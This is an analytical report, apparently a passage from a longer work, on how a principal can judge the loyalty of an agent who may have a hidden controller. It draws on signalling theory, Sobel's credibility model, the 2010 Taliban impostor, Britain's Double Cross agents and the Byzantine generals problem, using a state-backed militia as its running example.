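The commander may also try to prove his loyalty himself. In Akerlof's used-car market, the owner of a good car can offer a warranty. The warranty costs him little because he expects few repairs, while the owner of a bad car would have to pay for a new gearbox. A buyer who sees the warranty can reasonably conclude that the car is good.

Economists study this as a *signalling game*, in which an informed sender chooses a message or an action and an uninformed receiver responds. Joel Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a *separating equilibrium* as one in which different types of sender never send the same signal, so the receiver can infer the type from the signal. For the separation to last, a loyal agent must find the signal worth sending and a disloyal one must not. This is usually possible only if sending the signal is a greater burden for the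 disloyal agent.

An expensive signal is no use if it costs everyone the same and the enemy has more to gain. Suppose that acceptance by the state is worth 5 to a loyal commander, who gets rifles and pay, and 40 to the enemy. If the state demands a deposit, the deposit must exceed 40 to deter the enemy, but a loyal commander won't pay more than 5. A deposit of 20 would be worse than none, since only the enemy would pay it.

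A raid on an enemy ammunition depot is more promising. A loyal militia might suffer casualties equivalent to a loss of 3, but an enemy that ordered its own militia to carry out the raid would lose the depot. The enemy would still give up a depot worth 15 for an opportunity worth 40, but it would not give up a depot worth 50. If the state had offered less, so that acceptance was worth only 10 to the enemy, the loss of the smaller depot would have been enough to deter it. A principal that limits its exposure can therefore get convincing evidence from a smaller sacrifice.

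A signal of loyalty can work without hurting the loyal agent, as long as an enemy would lose too much by copying it. For example, a commander with nothing to hide loses only an afternoon when he lets officials interview each of his fighters alone, but he risks exposure if the enemy trained half of them.

The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta applied this reasoning to trust in *Trust in Signs* (2001). They separate the hidden qualities that make someone trustworthy (*krypta*) from the visible signs of those qualities (*manifesta*). The truster sees only the signs, so deciding whether to trust a person means deciding whether to trust the signs. An untrustworthy person who displays them is a *mimic*. Signs that are practical for a trustworthy person to display, but not for a mimic, are safe to rely on. Many signs are only partly reliable, because some mimics will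 display them while others give up.

Bacharach and Gambetta also argue that if you have had good dealings with someone before, you don't need fresh signs of his good character, but you do need to know that this is the same person. People can associate a whole reputation with a name, a face or a signature, and a mimic who copies one of these acquires that reputation without earning it.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that two states that fear each other can use *costly reassurance* to show that neither plans to attack. A state makes a concession small enough that a peaceful state would risk the other side exploiting it, but too large for an aggressive state to make just to lull its opponent. Kydd applies this idea to the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union accepted unequal cuts in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range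 missiles, announced a cut of half a million troops the following year, and left Afghanistan. In his reading, an expansionist Soviet leadership would have found such steps hard to justify as a trick.

Kydd's method also applies to the militia, but with one difficulty. The Soviet Union was openly the party making concessions. When a militia raids a depot, officials have to estimate how much the raid hurt an enemy that may secretly control the militia. If it does, it has every reason to exaggerate its losses, and it may have emptied the depot the night before.

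### The wrong man at the peace talks

In 2010, a man claiming to be Mullah Akhtar Mohammad Mansour, one of the Taliban's most senior leaders, met several times with Afghan and NATO officials to discuss ending the war in Afghanistan. According to most accounts, he also met President Hamid Karzai, though Karzai denied it. That November, officials admitted that the man was not Mansour.

His introduction looked reasonable. The Guardian (2010) reported that NATO had captured a Taliban commander in Kandahar, and that the Afghan government wanted him released because he was a long-standing contact. In return for his freedom, the commander offered to put officials in touch with Mansour. The American general then in charge approved, and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, took over the contact.

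After the first meeting, officials checked the visitor's identity by showing photographs of him to Taliban detainees thought to know Mansour, and the detainees "signed off", an Afghan leader said in NDTV's *Taliban leader in secret talks was an impostor*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The Americans also used intercepted communications to look into his background, according to an account by The Times relayed in Fox News' *British intelligence agency funded Taliban impostor*.

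The photographs probably deserved less weight than they got. A prisoner may say yes to please his captors, or to mislead them, or because he last saw Mansour ten years ago. Suppose detainees would confirm the real Mansour 90% of the time and an impostor 60% of the time. If officials were evenly divided beforehand, confirmation should only have raised the probability that he was genuine to 60%. (These percentages are invented, but it is hard to think of realistic ones that would justify much confidence.)

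But other evidence suggested that the visitor wasn't Mansour. A senior American official quoted in Hot Air's *Karzai aide* (2010) said that the man was a few inches shorter than Mansour was supposed to be and hadn't brought the people he had promised. He asked for safe return, jobs for fighters and the release of prisoners, but not for foreign troops to leave. The journalist Gareth Porter, in Global Issues' *An Overeager Petraeus Ignored Danger Signs on Taliban Imposter* (2010), called this the first warning, because the Taliban had consistently demanded a withdrawal in public and through intermediaries. Porter is harsh about the American command, and a real negotiator might well have been more flexible in private than in public. Still, someone who only wants to be invited back has an obvious reason to offer what his hosts hope to hear.

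His attendance was evidence against his being the real Mansour, who would have taken an enormous risk by coming. Taliban leaders feared that NATO would use a meeting to locate and kill them, whereas an impostor had much less to fear. The officials then paid him to return, which made coming back even more attractive to a fraud. The Guardian put the payments at tens of thousands of dollars, while The Times reported several hundred thousand.

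After the third meeting, a man who had known Mansour years earlier finally exposed the impostor by telling Afghan officials that he didn't recognise him. The officials could have asked someone who had known Mansour much sooner. Mansour had been a minister in the Taliban government, and several former Taliban sat in the Afghan parliament and on Karzai's peace council (Associated Press, 2010).

The governments involved blamed each other, but the mistake doesn't seem to have been one agency's carelessness. The Guardian describes British and American officials who had doubts all along but were overruled by more excited colleagues. Bayes' rule only helps people who are willing to lower their estimates, and an Afghan official quoted in Channel 4 News' *Afghanistan* (2010) admitted to "wishful thinking on our part".

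Knowing that he wasn't Mansour did not reveal who controlled him. Afghan officials thought he was a shopkeeper from Quetta, Pakistan. He may have come for the money, or the Taliban or Pakistani intelligence may have sent him to find out what Kabul was offering. He was not an isolated case. A senior NATO official said in The National's *Afghanistan negotiated with Taliban impostor* that about 40% of the men who surrendered as Taliban fighters might not have been fighters at all.

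### Why an enemy would serve honestly

If vetting can't settle the matter, officials may prefer to wait and see how the militia behaves. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) explains why months of good service may be nearly worthless as evidence of loyalty, even though they feel like strong evidence.

His model has a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on what the sender reports. The sender is either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The receiver doesn't know which. They deal with each other repeatedly, and some occasions matter more than others. After each one, the receiver finds out whether the report was true. A friend always tells the truth, so a single lie proves the sender is an enemy.

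An enemy can therefore deceive the receiver only once, and has to choose when. Say the militia will report on enemy movements on four occasions, with stakes of 1, 3, 10 and 40. The state gains the stake if it acts on a true report and loses it if it acts on a false one, and the enemy's gains and losses are the reverse. If the state believes every report until it catches a lie, the enemy's total depends on when it first lies:

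| First lie | Stake | Cost of earlier true reports | Enemy's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st occasion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2nd occasion | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3rd occasion | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 4th occasion | 40 | 14 | 26 |

An enemy that controls the militia does best by telling the truth in the first three reports and lying in the fourth, when it matters most. A loyal militia would also tell the truth in the first three, so by Bayes' rule those reports don't change the probability of rival control. If it was 20% before the first report, it is still 20% before the fourth.

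The state may still be right to believe the fourth report. With equal gains and losses and an 80% chance that the agent is a friend, acting on the report is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 24. The state also got 14 units of true information from an enemy who was only building credit. But it would be wrong to treat those reports as a reason to raise the stakes further.

Good service can be informative when the receiver is more suspicious. Suppose two occasions have stakes of 10 and 40, and there is only a 40% chance that the militia is a friend. An enemy that always told the truth the first time, or always lied, would not have a stable strategy. If an enemy always told the truth the first time, the state would still see a 40% chance of friendship and ignore the second report, so the enemy would have helped the state for nothing. If an enemy always lied the first time, one true report would prove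 friendship, so an enemy would do better to tell the truth and wait for the second occasion.

In equilibrium, the enemy tells the truth on the first occasion two thirds of the time. A true report then raises the probability of a friend from 40% to 50%. At 50%, the state is indifferent between acting on the second report and ignoring it, and it acts half the time. The enemy is also indifferent between lying now, which gains it 10, and telling the truth, which loses it 10 but gives it a 50% chance of gaining 40 later. The state learns something from a true first report because some enemies would have lied and given themselves away. In general, good service is evidence of loyalty only to the extent that a disloyal agent would have betrayed the principal by then.

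The receiver in Sobel's model recognises a lie afterwards, but real officials often can't tell betrayal from bad luck. In 1992, Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque extended the model to senders who sometimes make honest mistakes, and found that a dishonest sender could mislead people repeatedly and still keep some credibility.

Britain ran agents in much this way during the Second World War. MI5, its domestic security service, captured German spies who arrived in the country and persuaded some of them to work for Britain, while others volunteered. They kept reporting to Germany, but Britain decided what they said. In this report's terms, German intelligence was the principal and Britain the hidden controller. In January 1941, a committee under the Oxford historian John Masterman began meeting to choose which true information the agents could pass on. It was called the Twenty Committee because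 XX, the Roman numeral for twenty, is also a double cross.

The best known of these agents was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom MI5 called Garbo. He told the Germans that he had recruited a network of informants across Britain, all of them imaginary. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, he posted an accurate warning, but MI5 made sure it arrived too late. The Germans regretted the delay but admired the report. To explain why his informant in Liverpool had not reported the ships leaving for Africa, Garbo said the man had fallen ill. He later reported that the informant had died, MI5 placed a death notice in a local newspaper, and the Germans agreed to support the supposed widow.

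In June 1944, Garbo warned his German contacts of the Normandy landings a few hours before they began, again too late to be useful. Three days later, he used the trust he had gained to report that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. German commanders kept strong forces around Calais for weeks. Historians disagree about how much Garbo contributed to this, since other deceptions also suggested Calais and German commanders already expected an attack there. But Germany awarded him the Iron Cross that summer, so his contacts evidently didn't hold the report against him.

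Britain defeated several of the methods the Germans used to check their agents. The Germans could compare one spy's reports with another's, but MI5 controlled practically all of the German spies in Britain, so the reports supported each other. They could also demand that an agent do something that would harm Britain. In 1943, they expected Eddie Chapman, a British safe-breaker they had trained as a saboteur, to blow up an aircraft factory north of London. MI5 made the site look wrecked from the air and got a story into the press. Chapman's German employers accepted this as evidence of the sabotage, which would have been an excellent signal of his loyalty if Britain had really lost the factory.

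### Starting small

The natural reply to Sobel is to start with low stakes and raise them gradually. Joel Watson studied this approach in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and a 2002 follow-up. In his model, two partners are each unsure whether the other wants lasting cooperation or would rather take what is available and leave. If the stakes are large at first, suspicion may prevent them from dealing at all. Small enough stakes let partners who want to cooperate do so, however pessimistic they were initially, because an early betrayal does them little harm. Partners who prefer to betray have reason to do so early, so those who remain are increasingly likely to be sincere.

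Watson and Sobel make different assumptions about disloyal agents, which is why they seem to disagree about whether good service reveals anything. In Watson's model, an untrustworthy partner loses a lot by waiting, whereas in Sobel's, an enemy will wait if the final prize is large enough. The militia example can reconcile the two.

Let the stakes grow by a factor g from each occasion to the next, and let honest service cost the enemy a fraction c of the stake. If the enemy betrays the state now, it gains the stake. If it serves honestly once more, it pays c times the stake and can gain g times the stake next time. Waiting is therefore better when

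g − c > 1, or g > 1 + c

If honest service hurts the enemy as much as it helps the state, c is 1, and the enemy will wait only if the stakes more than double each time. If the state makes each stake slightly less than double the last, the enemy has a reason to betray it on the first occasion, when the state has only 1 to lose. At that rate, the state could raise the stakes from 1 to 40 in six steps.

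Now suppose the enemy loses only a tenth of the stake by serving honestly. The state has to raise the stakes by less than 10% each time, so it needs 39 steps to reach 40. If the enemy loses nothing by serving honestly, any increase makes waiting worthwhile, and small tests will reveal nothing, however many the state runs.

A small test is therefore useful only if passing it would harm a hidden controller. Patrolling a road that the enemy doesn't use, or driving off bandits who rob both sides, does the enemy no harm. Neither does providing information after the event. The Germans received a great deal of accurate material from Garbo, but if they had counted only what arrived in time to act on, they would have found much less.

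How quickly the state can raise the stakes also depends on the enemy's patience. If there is a one in four chance between occasions that the commander dies, the war ends or the officials lose interest, waiting is less attractive. With c at a tenth, the state could then raise the stakes by up to about 46% each time and reach 40 in ten steps. But a principal can't count on the enemy being in a hurry. Britain spent three and a half years building up its agents' credibility before the Normandy landings.

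The state has to keep to its slow schedule even when the militia appears to have proved itself and the commander complains, perhaps rightly, that he has earned better. If a slow schedule would make every enemy betray the state on the first occasion, then honest service on that occasion would seem to prove the militia loyal, and the officials would be tempted to speed up. But an enemy who expects them to reason like this will serve honestly once and wait for the rifles. Watson's 1999 paper is largely about this problem, which arises because partners who can rewrite their agreement will be tempted to speed it up.

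## What changes when a rival can also direct the agent?

Raising the stakes slowly can expose an enemy that already controls the militia, but it doesn't protect against one that bribes the commander later. The calculations so far treated the militia's type as fixed. Real agents change sides because someone pays them, threatens their families or takes over their organisation, and earlier evidence of their loyalty then becomes outdated.

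Suppose a militia has passed the officials' original check, which leaves a 5.3% chance that the enemy controls it. Each month, the enemy has a 1% chance of winning over a militia it doesn't yet control. Among the harmless militias that pass, three are loyal for every one that is self-interested, which puts the break-even probability of enemy control at 16.7%. The probability rises to 16.0% after twelve months and 16.9% after thirteen, when the officials should stop relying on the militia even though nobody has done anything suspicious. Passing the check therefore justifies relying on a militia only for a limited time, which is shorter the harder the enemy tries to win it over.

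Whether the enemy succeeds depends on what each side offers the commander and on what he wants.

### Two principals bidding for one agent

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) presents a general model of an agent with several principals. Sometimes the principals choose to share an agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through the same broker. In other cases the agent already makes a decision that affects them all, as a firm does when state and federal governments both tax it. A commander who holds a valley between two armies is in the firm's position, because both armies have to deal with him.

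In the model, each principal announces what it will pay the agent for each possible outcome. A payment can be negative, like a fine. The agent adds up the offers and decides what to do. The principals see the outcome but not what the agent did.

In the militia example, the state is better off by 50 if the commander holds the valley than if he opens it to the enemy (+10 instead of −40). Suppose the enemy gains whatever the state loses. In equilibrium, each side offers him 50 more for the outcome it wants than for the other, so he earns the same either way. Bernheim and Whinston prove that when the principals' interests are exactly opposed, the agent takes whichever action he would accept the least money to take. The commander's own sympathies therefore matter a great deal, since a slight preference for the state is enough to keep the valley closed.

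This depends on each principal taking the other's offer into account. If the state doesn't know the enemy has approached the commander, it has no reason to match the offer, and he compares an extra 50 with his ordinary pay. Bernheim and Whinston also assume that any principal can end the arrangement by imposing a large enough fine. They leave out bribery because a briber has no established power to set the agent's terms and must bargain with him. A hidden controller is usually closer to a briber than to a tax authority.

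Principals who want roughly the same thing have a different problem. If two allied states support the militia, each gets only part of the benefit when the commander works harder, but each would bear the full cost of paying him more. Bernheim and Whinston work out a special case in which the agent dislikes risk and works harder only if the gap between his pay for good and bad results widens, and the allies therefore get too little effort. They suggest that the allies could pay an intermediary who alone deals with the agent, but this fails if anyone else can deal with the agent directly.

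Rivals can also use threats. In *Damned If You Do and Damned If You Don't*, Dutta, Levine and Modica study principals who commit to costly rewards or punishments and see only imperfect signs of what the agent did. In their main example with two principals, both typically randomise. They find that the principals never do better with rewards than with punishments, and sometimes do worse. One likely reason is that a principal has to pay a reward when the agent obeys, but has to carry out a threat only when the agent seems to have disobeyed. An enemy holding the commander's brother in prison may therefore spend less to influence him than a state that pays his salary.

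### What a principal can offer against defection

A principal that knows a rival may approach its agent can try to make defection unattractive in advance. *An Economic Analysis of Military Intelligence* (Ho, 2007) works out what this would cost. Country A suspects that country B has a new weapon and hires a spy to find out. If the weapon exists and the spy does his work, he will find proof. He can't fake proof, so a report that there is a weapon is reliable. But if he reports finding nothing, there may be no weapon, he may not have looked, or he may have found it and taken B's money to keep quiet.

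A bonus for finding the weapon is enough to keep the spy from being lazy, but preventing defection costs more because B can raise its bid. Pay can secure a spy's loyalty only when his employer values the secret more than the enemy values hiding it. Suppose being ready for the weapon is worth 30 to A, which would otherwise stay unprepared, and keeping A unprepared is worth 20 to B. B will pay the spy up to 20, so A must promise him at least 20 for proof, which leaves A a benefit of at most 10. If keeping A unprepared were worth 35 to B, A would have to pay 35 for information worth 30, so it shouldn't hire the spy.

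Paying the militia to stay loyal would cost the state more than its loyalty is worth. A loyal militia is worth 10 more to the state than no militia, while the enemy would gain 50 by turning it. Limiting the state's exposure reduces both the damage a turned militia could do and the amount the enemy would pay to turn it. But as long as the enemy gains whatever the state loses, turning a loyal militia is worth 10 to the enemy plus any damage the militia can then do, so matching the enemy's offer with rewards alone would still cost too much. Pay works only if turning the militia is worth less to the enemy than its loyalty is worth to the state. If turning the commander were worth 8 to the enemy, the state could pay him 8 to stay loyal and still come out ahead by 2.

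Ho lists two remedies that don't require outbidding the enemy: patriotism and the prospect of future work. A patriotic spy who switched sides would lose something a bribe can't replace. This fits the experience of intelligence officers. CIA's *Observations on Double Agent* treats an agent's original or primary affiliation as the most important clue to what he will do later, and advises officers to ask whether that affiliation was voluntary, how long it lasted and how intense it was. A spy may also refuse a bribe to protect his future earnings. If he makes 3 a year more from A than he could elsewhere, a single payment of 20 will tempt him unless he expects at least seven more years of work. However, the enemy could offer him a salary too, and the prospect of future work fades as a war nears its end.

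Ho's last remedy is to hire two spies and let them compete. If only one brings proof, that spy gets a prize and the other gets nothing. If both report finding nothing, each gets a moderate fee. B still gains 20 from hiding the weapon. A sets the fee at 10, so B would have to spend slightly more than 20 to bribe both spies. B will therefore bribe only one, the other will report the weapon, and A will pay a prize that can be well below 20.

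Ho doesn't discuss what the scheme costs when there is no weapon. Both spies then honestly report nothing and A owes them 20, whereas a single-spy contract would have cost A nothing. With a prize of 9, the two-spy scheme is cheaper on average only if the chance of a weapon is above about 65%. B's only reason to pay one spy is the hope that the other knows nothing, but in Ho's equilibrium both have done the work, and B should realise this. Competition between the spies is also useless if one enemy controls both, as Germany's experience with MI5 showed.

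### When trust makes betrayal more attractive

Intelligence officers use the term *double agent* narrowly. The Cipher Brief's *The Kremlin Files* reserves it for an agent whom one service knowingly directs against another. By this definition, Aldrich Ames, who spied on the CIA for Moscow, was a *penetration* and not a double agent.

In *Trusting a Double Agent* (Grant, 2021), the double agent may have no settled loyalty. Two rival intelligence organisations each decide whether to trust her, and she decides which to align with. She wants an intelligence advantage, which she can get only at the expense of an organisation that trusts her. The more one organisation trusts her, the more she stands to gain by siding against it.

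A simpler game with invented numbers shows the logic. The commander takes money from both sides and has to choose which to betray before he knows whether the state will trust him on a given occasion. Betraying the state brings him 10 if it trusts him and nothing if it doesn't. Betraying the enemy always brings him 4, because the enemy keeps entrusting him with a little. If the state trusts him, it gains 10 when he is on its side and loses 40 when he isn't.

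If the state always trusts him, he will betray it, since that is worth 10 to him and betraying the enemy is worth only 4. If it never trusts him, he will betray the enemy, and officials will turn away a man who is on their side. In the only stable outcome, both sides randomise. The state trusts him 40% of the time, which makes betraying it worth 4 on average, the same as betraying the enemy. He sides with the state 80% of the time, which leaves officials indifferent between trusting him and not. Grant finds an equilibrium of this kind, in which one organisation randomises between trust and distrust and the agent randomises her allegiance.

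In practice, officials could act on some of the commander's reports and ignore others without tossing a coin, as long as he couldn't predict which ones they would act on. But they shouldn't expect much from this, because at 80% the state does no better on average than if it had nothing to do with him.

Under this mixture, entrusting more to an agent makes betrayal more tempting but not more likely, because the state relies on the agent less often. If betraying the state were worth 20 to the commander instead of 10, the state would trust him only 20% of the time instead of 40%, and he would still side with it 80% of the time. If the officials were slow to notice and kept trusting him 40% of the time, he would betray them every time.

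Grant also shows that both organisations can fully trust the agent only if some agents are loyal to one side or the other. If both fully trusted an agent who only wants profit, the agent would betray whichever organisation had more to lose, and that organisation would anticipate this. When some agents are loyal, each organisation can look for evidence of loyalty, and the two may reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

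Suppose half of all agents are loyal to the state and half to the enemy. Each side runs its own independent check, which passes 90% of the agents loyal to it and 10% of the others. Each side can then be 90% sure that an agent who passes its check is loyal to it, which is enough to justify trust at the militia's stakes. But 9% of agents will pass both checks, so both sides will have good reason to trust someone who is betraying one of them. In a similar case in May 1987, the KGB sent Aleksandr Zhomov to the CIA's Moscow station as a false volunteer. According to CIA's *Article Exemplar 1 from Studies Writers Guide 2025* (2025), the CIA accepted him as a source, and he became an important channel for disinformation that helped protect Ames.

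Grant's model would be hard to test against such cases because the test requires knowing which side an agent had chosen at each moment, and historians often can't tell even after the files are opened. SNOW, the first agent in Britain's Double Cross network, worked for both German and British intelligence before and during the Second World War, and his true allegiance is still uncertain, according to *Double Agent SNOW*. Officials who wanted to use the model would also have to know what betrayal was worth to the agent and how far the enemy trusted her, and a double agent has strong reason to hide both.

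### How long can an agent serve two rivals?

Some agents serve both sides because both can coerce them. *Le Bureau des Légendes* (Galiani and Mettola La Giglia, 2026) models a mole whom two rival agencies coerce at the same time. He survives only while both want to keep him, which is true within a range of beliefs that the paper calls the *corridor of survival*.

Invented figures show how little room a mole can have between losing A's trust and being arrested by B. Suppose A will abandon him if it thinks there is less than a 60% chance that he is really working for it, and B will arrest him if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that he is leaking to A. He has to leak to keep A's trust, but a leak may leave a trace, such as a record of who borrowed a file. B starts with a suspicion of 10% and finds a trace that is twice as likely if he is the leaker as if he is not. By Bayes' rule,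 its suspicion rises to 18%. A second trace of the same kind raises it to 31%, which is enough for B to arrest him. If he stops leaking to avoid this, he loses A's trust. Galiani and Mettola La Giglia call this "self-destructive experimentation", because B learns about the mole from the leaks he makes to survive.

They conclude that the arrangement must eventually collapse. B's beliefs keep changing as evidence comes in, and small risks accumulate. A mole with a 5% chance of exposure each month has only a 29% chance of lasting two years. The model also has a last period, after which nobody has a future relationship to protect. Cooperation fails in that period. Everyone expects this in the period before, so cooperation fails then too, and so on back through the earlier periods. This last-period argument is less convincing for real moles, who seldom know when their service will end, though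 the accumulating risk would still eventually expose most of them.

Better monitoring should shorten the mole's career, since B then learns more from each trace. If a trace were five times as likely to come from a leaker, a single one would raise B's suspicion from 10% to 36%. The effect of harsher punishment is harder to predict, because a frightened mole may leak less and leave fewer traces, but A then has less reason to keep him. Galiani and Mettola La Giglia relate the expected length of the mole's career to monitoring, punishment and the cost of protecting him.

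They also find that duration falls exponentially as the number of rival agencies grows, a steeper decline than if each agency had the same independent chance of exposing the mole. If that chance were 5% a month, he could expect to last 20 months with one agency watching, about 10 with two and 7 with three. Under an exponential decline, if the second agency cut his time to 10 months, the third would cut it to 5.

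Galiani and Mettola La Giglia say that their predictions are consistent with history, from Kim Philby to the mole hunts of the Cold War. Philby fits poorly because the mole in their theory is coerced, while The Cipher Brief's *A Cold War Spy Dossier Revealed with Lessons for Today* describes the Cambridge spies as ideologically motivated. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2022) draws on interviews with "M.", a double agent who worked for the Dutch Security Service and the CIA against East German intelligence from the 1960s through the 1990s. The prediction that a mole's career eventually ends is consistent with a career of any length, whether one month or M.'s three decades. The theory's upper limits on duration would be a sharper test, but applying it would require measuring what each agency believed and how well it could trace leaks.

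There is also no reliable count of cases. Historians mostly learn about double agents who were exposed or whom a service chose to reveal. Official statistics may be misleading. The Cipher Brief's column on Russian methods reports that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, claims to catch hundreds of spies a year, but that it invented most of them or ran them itself.

### Reports that an interested party may have dictated

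A rival that can sometimes dictate what an agent reports can mislead the principal without turning the agent completely. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study this problem in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* and find that a less trustworthy source can be more useful.

In their example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good economy, the firm earns 1 from a large investment and 3/4 from a small one. In a bad economy, it loses 1 from a large investment and 1/4 from a small one. It therefore invests a large amount if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, a small amount if it is between 25% and 75% sure, and nothing if it is less sure than that. Without further information, it invests a small amount and expects a profit of 1/4.

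The leader publicly commissions a report from the central bank and decides how informative it will be. The bank's *credibility* is the probability that it produces the report as announced. Otherwise the leader secretly picks the message, and she always picks "good".

Suppose first that the bank is fully credible. The leader's best report reads "good" three quarters of the time in a good economy and one quarter of the time in a bad one. After a "good" report, the firm is 75% sure the economy is good, so it invests heavily and expects a profit of 1/2. After a "bad" report, it is 25% sure, so it still makes a small investment and expects a profit of 0. The leader makes the report just inaccurate enough to keep the firm investing in this case. The two reports are equally likely, so the firm's average profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.

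If credibility falls to 2/3 and the leader commissions the same report, "good" makes the firm only 62.5% sure that the economy is good, because she might have dictated it, so the firm does not invest heavily. To make good news believable again, she has to commission a report that always reveals the truth. The firm then sees "good" in every good economy and, because of her interference, in a third of bad ones, so "good" makes it exactly 75% sure. A "bad" report now proves that the economy is bad, so the firm invests nothing and avoids a loss. It sees "good" two thirds of the time and expects a profit of 1/2 each time, for an average profit of 1/3.

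| Credibility of the bank | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% to 100% | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 66.7% | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 66.7% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Just below 2/3, even a report designed to reveal everything can no longer make the firm 75% sure, so the leader tells it nothing useful. Her average investment drops from 4/3 to 1, and the firm loses everything it had gained from her weaker position.

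Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such a collapse can happen, for some starting beliefs and some level of credibility, whenever the truth in some state of the world would give the sender less than she could hope for. It rarely happens at full credibility. In the example, the leader loses nothing as the bank's credibility falls from 100% to 75%, but once it reaches 2/3, a further small drop ends the communication. Officials therefore can't assume that a source that has stayed useful through several minor scandals will stay useful after another.

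Mistrust helps the firm only because the firm knows how credible the bank is and the leader knows that the firm knows. Suppose the bank's credibility is 2/3 but the firm believes it is 100%. The leader can keep her original, blurred report, and the firm will invest heavily whenever the report is "good". The firm's average profit falls to 1/6, less than it would have earned by ignoring the bank. A state whose agent has a hidden controller is closer to this situation, since the controller will try to keep the state from suspecting interference.

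The state could still use the leader's remedy if it suspects that the enemy sometimes dictates what the state's inspectors report about the militia. It can require the inspectors to state bad news plainly, for example by giving the exact number of missing rifles instead of a general rating. A clean report would then be more convincing, as long as the inspectors are free to report the truth often enough.

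Lipnowski and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Guillaume Fréchette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego of how a sender's credibility affects the information she provides. The experiment used a version of the underlying theory with two states of the world and only two choices for the receiver. With two choices, a fully credible sender has no reason to blur her bad news, because there is no milder response she could get from the receiver by doing so. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether a receiver gains when credibility falls.

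## What if the agent is a group with mixed loyalties?

The calculations so far have given the militia a single type, as if it were one person. But a militia of fifty men can include loyal fighters, men who joined for the pay, and one who reports to the enemy. Before officials rely on it, they need to know how many disloyal members it would take to do the harm they fear.

Sometimes one disloyal member is enough to betray a militia, since a single guard can unlock the armoury at night. If the fighters vote on whether to surrender the valley, it takes a majority. If they do whatever the commander orders, his loyalty matters much more than theirs. The same militia can therefore be safe to rely on for one task and dangerous for another.

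### When one disloyal member is enough

Suppose each of 50 recruits has a 2% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are loyal is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. The chance of at least one disloyal recruit is therefore about 64%.

Now suppose each recruit must pass the officials' original check, which catches 80% of the disloyal and wrongly rejects 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule, a recruit who passes has about a 0.45% chance of being disloyal. The state would need to check about 56 candidates to get 50 men who pass, and the chance that at least one of those 50 is disloyal would still be about 20%.

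| Size of the group | At least one disloyal member, no check | At least one disloyal member, after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 4% |
| 50 | 64% | 20% |
| 200 | 98% | 60% |

An unchecked squad of ten is slightly safer than a checked unit of fifty. When one person could do the damage, officials may gain more by letting fewer people near the armoury than by improving the check. If a unit of fifty is worth 10 when everyone is loyal and −40 when anyone isn't, a 20% chance that someone is disloyal makes using the unit about as good for the state as doing without it.

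These figures depend heavily on the recruits' loyalties being unrelated. Imagine instead that all fifty come from one village and follow its elder, who has a 2% chance of working for the enemy. Each recruit still has a 2% chance of being disloyal, but the chance of at least one disloyal recruit drops from 64% to 2%. On the other hand, if one is disloyal, all of them are. The chance of a disloyal majority is also 2%, whereas with independent recruits it was practically zero. (Identical copies of an AI system would be close to this extreme.)

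Most real groups fall in between, because men join with their brothers or follow a friend from an earlier unit. So officials who interview each recruit separately should also find out who brought him.

### When the members have to agree

A small minority of traitors can disrupt a group's majority vote by telling different members different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) works out how many traitors such a group can survive. The paper is about keeping computer systems reliable when a faulty component may send conflicting information to other components, but it describes the problem in terms of an army.

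A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unsigned messages, a group with f traitors can guarantee this only if it has at least 3f + 1 members.

Three members therefore can't cope with even one traitor. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant A to attack, but lieutenant B tells A that the commander said to retreat. A can't tell whether B is lying or the commander is a traitor who gave them different orders. A has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, B is in the same position and has to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

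With a fourth member, the lieutenants can tell each other what they heard and follow the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. Larger groups with more traitors need to relay messages for more rounds.

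The guarantee assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that everyone notices when a message is missing. It also assumes that each member can contact every other member directly and that the loyal members follow the procedure exactly, though the traitors may do anything. Someone must set an upper limit on the number of traitors in advance, because that limit determines how many rounds the group needs. A militia whose messengers get lost and whose men misunderstand orders could tolerate fewer traitors, or none.

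Under these assumptions, a group of 50 can reach agreement despite having up to 16 traitors. If each recruit independently has a 2% chance of being disloyal, the group will have one traitor on average, and the chance of more than 16 is negligible. So the same 50 men who had a 64% chance of including someone who might open the armoury could almost certainly agree on a plan. But the procedure protects only their agreement, so a traitor could still pass the plan to the enemy. It also fails if a faction of 20 shares a controller.

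Lamport and colleagues showed that the loyal members can agree, however many traitors there are, if nobody can forge a signed message. B can no longer invent an order, because he would need the commander's signature on it. If the commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants can catch him by comparing their copies.

### When the commander decides

If the men obey their commander in everything, the state can treat the militia as one agent with his loyalties, and the earlier calculations apply. Vetting is easier because officials can concentrate on him, but if they are wrong about him, they lose the whole militia.

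Suppose the state could instead divide its support among five independent commanders. Each has a 10% chance of being controlled by the rival and could do a fifth of the damage a single commander could, 8 instead of 40. The expected loss is 4 either way. But the chance of at least one betrayal rises from 10% to 41%, while the chance of losing everything falls from 10% to one in 100,000. Dividing the support looks prudent if the state could survive losing one commander but not all five. It would be a mistake if any one of them could let the enemy into the valley.

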